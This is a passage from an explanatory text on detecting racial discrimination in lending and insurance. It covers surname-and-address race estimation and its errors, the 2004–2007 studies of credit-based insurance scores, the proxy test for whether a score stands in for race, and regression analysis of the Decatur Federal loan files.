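That would have fixed the arithmetic but not the problem of residents who never applied. Evans saw this and proposed a better comparison. She suspected that housing segregation might confine Black people of all incomes to certain areas, while white people with good incomes could live elsewhere. If so, the ratings would penalise well-qualified Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones. She suggested testing this on people who earned at least the median income of Amoco's applicants, which she presumed was in the company's computer.

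Suppose that 100,000 Black and 450,000 white residents of the invented city have high enough incomes. The totals in the previous table are consistent with very different results for these residents.

| | Qualified Black residents in low-rated areas | Qualified white residents in low-rated areas |
|---|---|---|
| Severe segregation at every income | 60,000 (60%) | 90,000 (20%) |
| Segregation mainly among poorer people | 35,000 (35%) | 135,000 (30%) |

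In the first case, a qualified Black resident is three times as likely as a qualified white one to face a low rating, although 60 per cent of the qualified people in the low-rated areas are white. In the second, the gap almost disappears. The court did not have the data to tell which was closer to the truth. Evans noted that Amoco had given a 2 to Buckhead and Ansley Park, both known as fairly prosperous white areas. This was some evidence against the plaintiff's theory, but two neighbourhoods were too few to settle the question.

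### Estimating race from names and addresses

Mortgage lenders are the main exception to the ban on asking. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* says that lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act generally must collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. A court order or an agreement with an enforcement agency can also require a lender to collect this information, but the new records would not show the race of people who had already applied.

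Regulators do not always use such powers well. In 1976, civil rights groups sued four federal agencies over their enforcement of fair-lending law. Three settled, and the Federal Reserve won but then voluntarily adopted many of the other agencies' commitments, according to Nash (2008), in *National Urban League v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency*. Progress on collecting data about business loans has also been slow. A 2023 rule required lenders making at least 100 covered loans a year to report details including race. A narrower version took effect in June 2026, but lenders need not comply until January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*.

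For other kinds of credit, an investigator can start with surnames. Researchers have long compiled lists of surnames common among groups such as Hispanic or Chinese Americans, and counted anyone with a listed surname as a member of that group. This works poorly when groups share names. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) points out that Lee is a common Asian surname, but most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black.

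The racial make-up of a census area is another clue, but it does not show which applicants a lender accepted there. Suppose 60 Black and 40 white people from one area apply and the lender accepts 50. If it accepts all the white applicants, it accepts only 10 of the 60 Black applicants, or 17 per cent. If it accepts no white applicants, it accepts 50 of the 60, or 83 per cent. The area's totals are the same in both cases. Even a perfect version of Cherry's chart, using applicants instead of residents, would have had this weakness.

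Researchers studying health care combined the two clues in a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ (the sum of the same product for every race)

P(race | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to a given racial group. P(area | race) is the share of that group who live in the area. The calculation below treats the invented city as the whole population and uses a surname whose bearers are 30 per cent Black and a neighbourhood of 4,000 Black and 1,000 white residents.

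| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Share of the group living in the neighbourhood | 4,000 ÷ 250,000 = 0.0160 | 1,000 ÷ 750,000 = 0.0013 |
| Product | 0.0048 | 0.0009 |
| **Probability** | **84%** | **16%** |

The neighbourhood is 80 per cent Black, and the surname raises the estimate slightly above that because people with it are slightly more likely to be Black than the city's residents in general. For someone with the same surname in a neighbourhood that is 5 per cent Black, the estimate is only 6 per cent. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. This is often untrue, for instance where relatives live near one another.

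The CFPB relied on estimates of borrowers' race in a series of car loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether these estimates were good enough evidence for actions with such large financial consequences.

### How wrong the estimates are

Xin and colleagues tested a version of the method that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They labelled each voter with the most probable race, and 81 per cent of the labels were right. But of the 433,825 Black voters, the method labelled only 280,480, or 65 per cent, as Black and 140,072 as white. The researchers report an accuracy of 73.9 per cent for Black voters, but that figure is the share of people labelled Black who were Black.

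Mislabelling of this kind tends to shrink a measured gap, because each labelled group contains people from the other. Chasalow and colleagues derive the effect for two groups in one area, assuming that a person's name is unrelated to the outcome once race is known:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "Black" labels that are wrong − share of "white" labels that are wrong)

If those shares are 20 and 10 per cent, a true gap of 15 points in acceptance rates appears as 10.5.

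Using the probabilities directly loses less information than giving each person a single label. A person with an 84 per cent chance of being Black counts as 0.84 of a Black applicant and 0.16 of a white one. When Chasalow and colleagues estimated the racial make-up of Florida's voters, single labels overstated the white share by 5.8 points, while probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

Gaps measured with probabilities are still biased, however. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (2024) that BISG understated the racial gap in small-business loan approvals by 43 per cent. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives the rounded gaps as 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 in the comparison. The comparison figure was based on race estimated from images, not on what borrowers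 reported.

Estimating race can also overstate a gap, particularly when the rule uses addresses, as Amoco's did. Xin and colleagues matched their voters to average car insurance premiums for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by reported race, and $3.42 higher by estimated race. Mixing up the groups would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71, so something else must have raised it.

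The likely reason is that the method uses address to estimate race, and address also affects the premium. It tends to label Black people in mostly white areas as white, and white people in mostly Black areas as Black. If premiums are higher in mostly Black areas, the people it labels Black will be concentrated where insurance costs most. Adjusting for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment reduced the difference to $1.74 by reported race and $2.27 by estimated race. If an investigator had applied the method to Amoco's files, it might have labelled Cherry as Black and counted Amoco's refusal of her as evidence of racial disparity. An investigator cannot correct for these errors with a fixed percentage, because whether the method overstates or understates a disparity depends on the case.

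Surnames cause a separate problem for married women. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used records of more than 38 million voters in six southern states. The race estimates, which again included first names, were right for 64.8 per cent of Asian men but only 55.2 per cent of Asian women, and for 85.8 per cent of Hispanic men but 79.0 per cent of Hispanic women. They were right slightly more often for Black women (77.8 per cent) than for Black men (76.0 per cent). The estimates for Black voters may be more accurate than in Xin and colleagues' study partly because Dasanaike used small census blocks, while Xin and colleagues used much larger ZIP code areas.

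Much of the gap in accuracy between men and women among Asian and Hispanic people comes from women who took the surname of a husband of another race. In North Carolina, Dasanaike looked up earlier surnames for some women who shared a surname and address with a man of another race. Using the earlier surname raised accuracy from 10.9 to 50.6 per cent for these Hispanic women and from 13.5 to 40.1 per cent for these Asian women.

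A newer statistical method, BIRDiE, corrects gaps measured with BISG. The correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, place and other recorded facts are known. This assumption could fail even if a lender does not score surnames, because a married surname also carries information about a woman's husband, and a couple's income or debts could affect whether she gets a loan. An investigator looking for discrimination against Asian women would have to be especially careful.

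### Privacy rules and the need to test

Keeping race out of a lender's files makes deliberate discrimination harder and protects private information, but it also makes unintentional discrimination harder to find. The Justice Department faced a similar conflict in 1979, when the Right to Financial Privacy Act interrupted its access to bank regulators' data. The regulators eventually agreed to hand over records after removing anything that identified customers. That protected the customers, but it would also have removed the names and addresses that an investigator needs to estimate race.

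Lenders' own testing depends on whether someone checks it. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which drew on 35 interviews with people involved in fair lending, found that official examinations had been the main reason for compliance work and that firms' testing methods varied widely. The CFPB dropped the effects test from Regulation B in July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, so lenders may now have less reason to test.

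European law generally bans processing especially sensitive data, which includes race, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act made an exception for companies that develop high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit. They could use such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. A bank that buys its scoring model can now use the exception too.

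The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that bias can come from how an organisation uses a system as well as from how a developer builds it. Its example is scoring tools for public permits, which could exclude some groups from services.

To meet the conditions, an organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must limit reuse of the sensitive data, control who sees it, keep it from other parties and record why the data was needed. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

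Critics disagree about whether this is enough. EDRi, a digital rights network, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data. Before the amendment was adopted, EU data protection authorities had asked for a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, according to The National Law Review. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) stresses the harm that biased AI can do to disabled people. Discrimination against them may be impossible to measure without data on disability.

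The new article lets organisations use sensitive data, but a lender that has never recorded race must still ask applicants, who may refuse, or estimate it. The article also extends this permission to banks and other users without requiring them to test. Its safeguards could obstruct a later investigation. The ban on sharing the data makes it difficult for an outside researcher to repeat a lender's test. If an applicant sues two years after a refusal, which is how long Cherry's case took to reach trial, the lender may already have deleted its records of race.

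## Studying a whole market: credit scores in car and home insurance

American insurers generally do not record their customers' race, so a regulator who suspected one of charging Black customers more could not check this in the company's files. Between 2004 and 2007, two states and two federal agencies instead studied the effects of credit scoring across whole markets. They collected records from many companies and added information about race from other sources. All four studies found that scores were lower on average among Black and Hispanic people or in the areas where they lived. The federal agencies also tested whether the scores predicted risk only because they acted as a proxy for race.

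### Why insurers turned to credit records

A credit-based insurance score is a number computed from a credit report to predict insurance claims. Late payments, debts close to the credit limit and applications for new credit usually make it worse, and a long credit history improves it. According to the FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), Fair Isaac released the first modern version for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. By 2007 the fifteen largest car insurers all used such scores.

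Fair Isaac and its competitors built these scores much as they built scorecards for lenders, but used claims instead of repayments. Many models predicted the loss ratio, which is the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it receives. Premiums already reflect age and driving record, so customers with a high loss ratio are riskier than those factors suggest.

Competition pushed insurers to adopt the scores. Suppose half of an insurer's drivers have low scores and cost it $158 a year each in claims, while the other half have high scores and cost $102. If the insurer ignores credit, it must charge everyone $130 to cover its claims. A rival that checks credit can charge the high-score drivers $115 and still make money, leaving the first insurer with the drivers who cost $158. According to the FTC, the insurer Progressive used better predictions in the early 1990s to win low-risk drivers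 whom other companies were overcharging. Many of those companies responded by using credit scores more.

Customers often could not see how their debts were related to their driving. Complaints to the Texas Department of Insurance about insurers' use of credit information rose from 40 in 2000 to more than 600 in 2002, according to its report *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas* (2004). With everything else equal, the effect of the credit score on the price ranged from 11 per cent at one insurer to 400 per cent at another.

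A lawsuit against any one company would have been difficult to prepare because most insurers kept their formulas secret and state insurance law generally allowed price differences justified by expected claims. Regulators first needed to know whether the scores predicted claims and how they affected different groups. Congress ordered the federal studies in the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003 and also asked whether another scoring model could predict about as well with less harm to protected groups.

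### What each study could see

Missouri had the least detailed data. Kabler (2004), in *Insurance-Based Credit Scores*, compared 12 insurers' average scores for each ZIP code with the 2000 census. He ranked scores from 0 to 100, with higher ranks better, and fitted a line showing how the average rank changed as the share of Black and Hispanic residents rose. The line gave an average rank of 57.3 for a ZIP code with no minority residents and 18.4 for one with only minority residents. The second figure extends the line slightly beyond the data, because no ZIP code in the state was entirely minority, although several were above 95 per cent.

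The gap between areas remained after Kabler accounted for income, education, marital status, unemployment and other differences, but its size varied greatly between companies. At one insurer the ranks were 59.5 and 2.1, and at another they were 50.8 and 33.0. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (2004), a group of community organisations, urged the federal agencies to find out why. Some formulas might have been less harmful than others, or the companies might have attracted different customers. ZIP code averages could not show which explanation was right.

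Kabler also estimated that individual minority customers were about 29 percentage points more likely than others to fall in the worst score ranges, but he used a statistical model to infer this figure from area averages. He had no claims data and did not test whether the scores predicted losses.

The Texas Department of Insurance used its regulatory powers to obtain individual records for about 2 million policies from six groups of insurers. It matched the customers with race information held by the state's public safety department. That database generally classed Hispanic people as white, so the insurance department identified them from a list of surnames. The race of almost a fifth of the car insurance customers remained unknown.

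Average scores were roughly 10 to 35 per cent worse for Black customers than for white customers, depending on the insurer, and 5 to 25 per cent worse for Hispanic customers. At one car insurer, Black drivers were 13 per cent of the customers whose race was known, but about 33 per cent of those in the worst score range and 2 per cent of those in the best. The data did not include anyone who had been unable to buy insurance.

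A month later the department published its analysis of claims. The 10% of customers with the worst scores typically had claims 1.5 to 2 times as high as the 10% with the best, even after the department accounted for factors such as age, driving record and location. For car insurance, customers with poor scores made more claims, but the department found little or no evidence that their individual claims were larger.

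In a letter introducing the analysis, the state's insurance commissioner, Montemayor (2005), wrote that he had expected the score to be a "surrogate for an unlawful factor". He concluded that it was not, because it improved predictions beyond what other factors, such as age and driving record, achieved. But the analysis did not include race, so it did not show how much of that improvement came from race.

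Montemayor also argued that the score was not a precise indicator of race, since some minority customers had good scores. Kabler had already answered a similar argument from Virginia's insurance regulator. If 60 per cent of minority customers and 30 per cent of other customers have poor scores, the score is a bad way to identify minorities, but it still affects them twice as often as it affects others.

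The two federal studies could address the question that Texas had left open. The table compares the information behind all four.

| Study | Records used | Source of race data | Outcome predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri, 2004 | ZIP code averages from 12 insurers | Census figures for each area | None |
| Texas, 2004–05 | About 2 million car and home policies | State records and surnames | Insurance claims |
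| FTC, 2007 | About 1.4 million car policies from 5 insurers | Social Security records, surnames and census figures | Insurance claims |
| Federal Reserve Board, 2007 | About 300,000 people's credit records | Mainly Social Security records | Repayment of debts |

### Testing whether a score stands in for race

The proxy test fits a model twice, first without race and then with it. If the score matters much less in the second model, it was getting part of its predictive power from race. For a simple model, the relationship is

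b(without race) = b(with race) + g × d

where:

- b(without race) is the difference in claims between low-score and high-score drivers when the model ignores race.
- b(with race) is the same difference among drivers of the same race.
- g is the difference in claims between Black and white drivers who have the same score.
- d is the Black share of low-score drivers minus the Black share of high-score drivers.

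The last term, g × d, is the proxy effect. It is zero if drivers with the same score have the same average claims regardless of race, or if the racial mix is the same at every score.

The insurer whose drivers cost $158 and $102 might have the following customers.

| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Black drivers | 400, costing $170 each | 100, costing $120 each |
| White drivers | 600, costing $150 each | 900, costing $100 each |
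| **All drivers** | **1,000, costing $158 each** | **1,000, costing $102 each** |

Low-score drivers cost $50 more than high-score drivers of the same racial group, so b(with race) is 50. Black drivers cost $20 more than white drivers with the same score, so g is 20. Black drivers make up 40 per cent of low-score drivers and 10 per cent of high-score drivers, so d is 0.3. The formula gives 50 + 20 × 0.3 = 56, which is the difference between $158 and $102.

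This shows how a score can predict claims within every group and still carry some information about race. If the score were only a proxy for race, low-score and high-score drivers of the same race would cost the same. Here, $50 of the $56 difference is unrelated to the racial mix, and the other $6 comes from it. Race may not be the cause of the extra $20 in claims. For example, Black drivers might live in areas with heavier traffic, a factor not included in the model.

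The same method gives the effect on prices. If the insurer ignores credit, everyone pays $130. If it charges $158 for low scores and $102 for high scores, Black drivers pay $146.80 on average, an increase of 12.9 per cent. Removing the proxy effect would change the two prices to $155 and $105, but Black drivers would still pay $145 on average, an increase of 11.5 per cent. Most of the increase remains because Black drivers have low scores more often, and low scores go with higher claims in both groups.

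Fitting a model with race and then ignoring race when setting prices closed the entire gap in the earlier example of a lender's area ratings, because the area had no bearing on anyone's qualifications.

### What the federal tests found

The FTC used a model in which the effects of different factors multiply, so the simple formula is only a guide to its results. Both versions of the model included other risk factors, and the second added neighbourhood income, race and ethnicity. The table compares what insurers paid out for the tenth of customers with the worst scores and the tenth with the best.

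| Type of car insurance | Without race and income | With race and income |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to other people's property | 1.70 times | 1.73 times |
| Injuries to other people | 2.20 times | 2.10 times |
| Collision damage to the customer's car | 2.03 times | 1.93 times |
| Theft, fire, vandalism and similar losses | 1.95 times | 1.74 times |

The score kept most of its predictive power in all four cases. The largest change was for theft and similar losses, where the extra cost of customers with the worst scores fell from 95 to 74 per cent, a reduction of more than a fifth in the score's apparent effect. The FTC treated this result with caution because it had used accidents to measure each area's risk, and they are a poor guide to the local risk of theft. Race may have stood in for differences in theft between neighbourhoods.

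For damage to other people's property, the score mattered slightly more after the FTC added race. Payouts for Black drivers were 7 per cent lower than for white drivers with the same score, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the formula, a negative g lowers b(without race), which helps to explain why leaving race out did not inflate the score's effect.

The FTC also calculated how using the score changed the predicted cost of customers in each group.

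| Group | Median position in the range of scores, out of 100 | Share whose predicted cost rose | Average change | Average change with the proxy effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23 | 64% | +10.0% | +8.9% |
| Hispanic | 32 | 53% | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Asian | 52 | 34% | −4.9% | −4.8% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 54 | 38% | −1.6% | −1.4% |

The proxy effect accounted for 1.1 of the 10 points for Black customers (about a ninth) and 0.7 of the 4.2 points for Hispanic customers (a sixth). These are changes in predicted claims, and the premiums companies actually charged could have changed by different amounts.

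Asian customers benefited more than white customers from the use of credit scores, even though their scores were slightly lower. Comparing the groups' scores alone would not have revealed this, because adding the score also changed the weights of the other factors. It reduced the penalties for having been with an insurer for a short time and for buying little liability cover, both of which were more common among Asian customers.

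Other inputs could also stand in for race. Including how long a customer had been with an insurer raised the predicted cost of Hispanic customers by 2.4 per cent, but the increase fell to 1.9 per cent when the FTC included race and income in fitting the model. This drop reflected a proxy effect that was, in proportion, slightly larger than the credit score's.

Errors in the race data may have made the estimated proxy effects, 1.1 and 0.7 points, somewhat too small. The Social Security records had no separate categories for Hispanic and Asian people before 1981, so the FTC filled gaps with surnames and census figures. Putting people in the wrong group tends to reduce the measured difference between groups, and therefore g.

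The Federal Reserve Board asked similar questions about lending and built its own scoring model to study them. It compared this model with two others and concluded that none was biased against a particular demographic group, according to a news summary reposted in KDnuggets' *Patterns in credit payment histories* (2007). Black and Hispanic people again had lower average scores. The Board did find that some information in credit records partly stood in for age, which slightly lowered older people's scores and somewhat raised younger people's. Dropping that information would have removed this effect, but the information also helped to predict repayment for other reasons.

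Insurers welcomed the two agencies' findings. In PropertyCasualty360's *Fed Finds No Race Bias in Credit Scoring* (2007), the president of the American Insurance Association, a trade group, stressed that the agencies had reached the same conclusion from different data. But the Federal Reserve had studied whether people repaid debts, so its results could not confirm the FTC's findings about car accidents.

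### The search for a fairer score

Congress had also asked for something close to a less discriminatory alternative. The FTC began by building an ordinary score from its own data. It had 180 facts about each customer's credit history and chose the 15 that together best predicted claims. Six of the 15 concerned missed payments or other delinquencies.

It then rebuilt the score while accounting for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. Thirteen of the 15 facts stayed the same. Another version used only white customers' data, so that differences between racial groups could not influence which facts were chosen. Eight facts changed, but the new ones measured similar things, such as missed payments and heavy debts. Both versions predicted claims about as well as the original and left Black customers' scores almost as low. This agrees with the proxy test, because removing an effect that accounts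 for a ninth of the gap cannot narrow it much.

Finally, the FTC built a score with a direct penalty for using facts that differed greatly between racial groups. This score left out missed payments and was based mostly on the number and types of accounts customers had. It put 14 per cent of Black customers in the worst tenth, compared with 27 per cent under the original score, but it predicted claims much less accurately.

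The FTC concluded that no readily available model met both of Congress's aims, but accepted that someone might still find one. Its search covered only information in credit reports. An insurer might do better by combining a weaker credit score with other information, such as more detailed driving records. The FTC did not report how accurate an alternative had to be to be acceptable, so readers had to judge for themselves whether the fairer score lost too much accuracy.

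### Data that insurers chose to provide

The FTC's policy records came from a study that the insurance industry had already paid for. Five companies in that study, with 27 per cent of the car insurance market, let the agency use their data, but others refused. One of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the report because of this. Harbour (2007), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, pointed out that the agency could have ordered companies to answer under oath, as it had recently done with 99 oil companies for a study of petrol prices.

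Harbour objected that the records did not identify each customer's insurer and that the FTC could not check how the insurers had selected the records. Minority and poor customers were under-represented, so staff gave the ones in the data extra statistical weight. High-risk drivers were probably missing too. The FTC had not analysed the prices customers actually paid, and Harbour thought the report described a hypothetical insurer instead of real ones. With better data, the proxy effect might have been larger.

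Three other commissioners, Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007), defended the report in a joint reply, *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras, Commissioner William E. Kovacic*. They wrote that the companies had given written assurances about the data in March 2007 and could face criminal liability if it was false. They also argued that the insurers could not have manipulated the racial results, because they did not know their customers' race. No group of companies would have customers matching the whole population, they added, so the FTC would have needed to weight any sample.

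They also cited a separate database of claims from most major insurers, which showed the same link between scores and claims. This only partly answers Harbour's objection, because the FTC had looked up the same customers in that database. It could therefore catch false claims records but not a biased choice of customers. In the later period that the FTC checked, the link was also much weaker for collision damage.

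The commissioners' comparison with Texas is more convincing. Texas had compelled insurers to provide data and had also found that low scores predicted claims and were more common among Black and Hispanic customers. But it had not included race in its model of claims, so the estimated size of the proxy effect, which Harbour doubted, still rested only on the volunteered data.

Outside critics were harsher. Four consumer and civil rights groups said the FTC's approach was like studying the health effects of smoking with data selected by the tobacco industry, the Honolulu Advertiser reported. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) objected that nobody had explained why credit should affect accidents. It argued that if insurers did not need an explanation, they could base prices on hair colour. The FTC itself had said there was not enough evidence to choose between the proposed explanations.

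A fifth commissioner, Jon Leibowitz, supported publication but called the results "no cause for celebration" and saw the differences in scores as a legacy of discrimination (Leibowitz, 2007, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*). The FTC later announced that it would probably use compulsory orders for its planned study of home insurance.

### State limits and Michigan's failed ban

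Most states had acted before the federal studies appeared. By June 2006, 48 had passed some law or rule on insurers' use of credit information, according to the FTC. Twenty-seven closely followed a model law written in 2002 by the National Conference of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers. The Louisiana Department of Insurance's *Report on insurers' practice of credit scoring* later counted 28 states that had adopted the model law in some form.

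Under the model law, an insurer may not refuse a customer or raise a price solely because of credit information. It must tell customers that it uses such information, explain any decision that goes against them and recalculate the price if the credit report turns out to be wrong. It must also file its scoring model with the state, which gives regulators access to the formula. An insurer can satisfy the ban on using credit alone by considering one other factor, and the model law does not require a test for racial differences.

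Hawaii banned credit information in car insurance by law, and California and Massachusetts did so in effect through their control of rates. Maryland and Oregon restricted its use for existing customers. To compare states with and without scores, the FTC looked at the share of drivers who had to buy insurance through state-run schemes because no company would accept them. In both groups of states, the share fell in the late 1990s and then levelled off. There was no visible sign that the scores had made insurance harder to get or that states without them were worse off.

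In Texas, Montemayor told lawmakers that he had no legal basis for banning a practice that claims data supported, even if it affected groups unequally. He warned that a ban without a new law could lead to several years of litigation. If the legislature wanted to end credit scoring, he recommended phasing it out to avoid sudden price rises.

In 2005, Michigan's insurance commissioner issued rules to ban the use of credit scores in pricing home and car insurance, and insurers sued. The Michigan Supreme Court struck down the rules in 2010 in *Insurance Institute of Michigan v Commissioner*. State law let insurers offer discounts that reflected lower expected losses, and the court held that the commissioner could not use regulations to forbid what the legislature had allowed. Evidence of unequal effects could not have changed the ruling, because the dispute was about who had the power to impose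 a ban.

### Suing one insurer: DeHoyos v. Allstate

Customers could also challenge one company's formula. In 2001, non-white customers in Texas and Florida filed a class action, *DeHoyos v. Allstate*, alleging that Allstate's credit scoring led it to charge them more than white customers for car and home insurance. They sued under federal civil rights laws, including the Fair Housing Act, which can apply to home insurance.

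Allstate argued that the McCarran–Ferguson Act, which leaves insurance regulation to the states, blocked the suit. That law protects state insurance rules from general federal laws that would "invalidate, impair, or supersede" them. In 2003 the Fifth Circuit let the case continue because Allstate had not identified a state rule or policy that the suit would undermine.

In 2007, a court approved a settlement in which Allstate agreed to revise its formula and make payments, so nobody proved at trial that the old formula discriminated. A lawsuit like this can give plaintiffs access to a company's actual formula and prices, which the FTC had not studied. But a confidential settlement process leaves the public with less evidence than a published market study.

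In *Ojo v. Farmers Group* (2011), the Texas Supreme Court held that state insurance law did not prohibit insurers from using a credit score merely because it affected racial groups unequally. This narrowed the grounds for federal lawsuits in Texas, because a claim based only on unequal effects could now conflict with state law. Allstate had failed to show such a conflict in its earlier case.

### Testing insurers' learned models

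Colorado has since made insurers responsible for checking their own models. A 2021 state law covers outside data about consumers, including credit scores, and the algorithms that use it. An insurer breaks the law if its use of the data correlates with a protected characteristic and disproportionately harms people who share it, and if that harm "exceeds the reasonable correlation" with losses and other insurance costs.

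This wording is close to the proxy test. In the invented example, an insurer could probably defend the $50 difference in claims between drivers of the same race, but would have more trouble defending the other $6. However, the law does not specify that calculation, so regulators have to turn its general standard into specific tests.

In 2023 Colorado's insurance division required life insurers to set up a system for overseeing their data and models, test for unfair discrimination and report to the division. In October 2025 the state extended these governance rules to car and health insurers. The reports go to the regulator, so outsiders cannot use them to compare insurers as Kabler did in Missouri.

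A draft testing rule for life insurance, also from 2023, shows how a more exact duty could work. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare acceptance rates and prices after accounting for factors such as age and the type of policy. They would not have to investigate further if the gap was less than five percentage points in acceptance, or less than 5 per cent in price. Errors in the race estimates could make a larger gap appear to fall below the threshold. With the error rates in the earlier example, which shrank a 15-point gap to 10.5, a true gap of 7 points in acceptance would appear as 4.9 and require no further investigation.

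New York's insurance regulator took a different approach in July 2024, issuing guidance that it expects insurers to follow steps resembling the effects test in credit law. The last step is to look for a less discriminatory alternative, which would require an insurer to repeat the FTC's search with its own data.

The proxy test needs some changes for a learned model, which has no single coefficient for the credit score. An investigator can instead copy the FTC's comparison of groups. The investigator fits the model once with race and once without it, and gives every customer the same race when predicting with the version that includes race. The difference between the two versions' average predictions for each group measures the proxy effect of all the inputs together.

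That comparison can also give a falsely low figure. If hundreds of inputs together predict race almost perfectly, the model may assign racial differences in claims to those inputs even when race is also an input. Treating everyone as the same race would then remove only part of the effect. An investigator could check for this by creating artificial claims data with a known racial difference, fitting the model to it and seeing how much of the difference the method finds.

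## Comparing loan files and checking human overrides

The insurance studies tested formulas, but staff can still discriminate by selectively overriding a fair formula. In the 1990s, the Justice Department and US bank examiners began to check lenders' decisions as well as their rules. They compared hundreds or thousands of files from one lender to see whether applicants with similar qualifications got the same answer. The lenders in the best-known cases denied discriminating and then settled, so no court ruled on the government's statistics.

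### Four thousand files at Decatur Federal

Some earlier cases had begun with a banker's careless remark. In 1974 a Cincinnati lender refused a mortgage to Robert Laufman, a white lawyer with a good income who wanted a house in a racially mixed neighbourhood. A vice-president told him by telephone that the area was "not under control", and Laufman took notes. Laufman's lawsuit established that the Fair Housing Act forbids lenders to refuse loans because of a neighbourhood's racial make-up, as Nash recounts in *The Origins of Fair Lending Litigation*.

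Lenders that said less were harder to catch. A high refusal rate for Black applicants did not by itself prove discrimination, because the applicants might have had lower incomes or worse credit records. Multinational Monitor (1992) complained that federal regulators had used this argument for 15 years as a reason not to investigate individual lenders. They had also been unwilling to review loan files systematically, though such a review could have shown whether the argument was right.

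The Justice Department reviewed the files of Decatur Federal, one of the largest mortgage lenders in Atlanta. The department's complaint, *United States of America v. Decatur Federal Savings and Loan Association* (1992), gives these rejection rates.

| Year | Black applicants | Share rejected | White applicants | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 101 | 43% | 1,809 | 14% |
| 1989 | 194 | 38% | 2,436 | 9% |
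| 1990 | 326 | 26% | 2,404 | 10% |

To find out whether qualifications explain such a gap, an investigator turns each file into a row of numbers, with the applicant's income, debts, missed payments, race and so on, and the lender's decision. The usual next step is a logistic regression:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + cR

Here p is the probability that the lender approves the loan, each X is a qualification, and R is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one. The computer finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the lender's past decisions. Lenders built scorecards with the same kind of equation, but normally fitted it to repayments.

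If race made no difference to the decisions, c would be close to zero. If c is −1.1, a Black applicant's odds of approval are a third of the odds for a white applicant with the same qualifications. When the white applicant has a 90 per cent chance of approval (odds of 9 to 1), the Black applicant has a 75 per cent chance (3 to 1).

The Justice Department's press release, *Department of Justice Settles First Race Discrimination Lawsuit Against Major Home Mortgage* (1992), says the analysis covered more than 4,000 of Decatur's files and found that race was a significant factor even after accounting for income, credit history, debts and other qualifications. Neither the release nor the complaint gives the size of the effect. Decatur denied discriminating and said it was settling to avoid the cost of litigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1992).

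The percentages in the table imply that Decatur rejected about 200 Black applicants in those three years. A regression can show that too many Black applicants were rejected, but somebody has to read the files to reliably identify the ones a fair lender would have accepted. The settlement compensated 48 people.

### How a regression can mislead

A regression can account only for recorded qualifications. Suppose a lender approves 90 per cent of applicants who have savings and 60 per cent of those who don't, whatever their race. If 80 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants have savings, the lender approves 84 white and 75 Black applicants. A regression that leaves out savings will attribute the 9-point gap to race. If Black applicants are instead stronger on the missing qualification, the regression can fail to detect real discrimination.

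Economists argued for years about a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study that added details of applicants' finances and credit histories to public data on mortgage applications from 1990. With other factors held constant, lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants about 1.6 times as often as white applicants, according to the Chicago Fed (1995). Critics blamed errors in the data, missing variables and an equation too simple for real lending decisions for the result.

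Discrimination can also affect an applicant's qualifications before staff record them in the loan file. In the Decatur consent decree, the Justice Department alleged that staff told white applicants what was wrong with their applications and reworked the applications to meet the lender's guidelines, but did not consistently do the same for Black applicants.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants meet a lender's limit on debts at first. Staff help 30 of the other 40 white applicants get under the limit, perhaps by suggesting that they pay off a small loan, but help only 10 of the other 40 Black applicants. The lender then approves everyone under the limit, which is 90 white and 70 Black applicants. A regression using the debts in the final files would show no effect of race, because people with the same recorded debts got the same decision. Recorded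 debt is a tainted control, a variable that already contains some of the discrimination the investigator is trying to measure. The investigator could find the 20-point gap by using the debts on the original applications, if the lender had kept them.

The choice of variables also determines what kind of discrimination the test can detect. If an investigator counts a proxy such as the invented scorecard's area rating as a qualification, the regression can still detect disparate treatment but will miss the proxy's disparate impact.

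People who never applied had no loan files to compare. The complaint alleged that Decatur had drawn its official lending area in 1979 largely along railway lines, leaving out more than 76 per cent of Fulton County's Black residents. Only about 6 per cent of its applicants between 1985 and 1990 were Black. For this part of its case, the department relied on evidence about maps, branches, advertising and sales calls.

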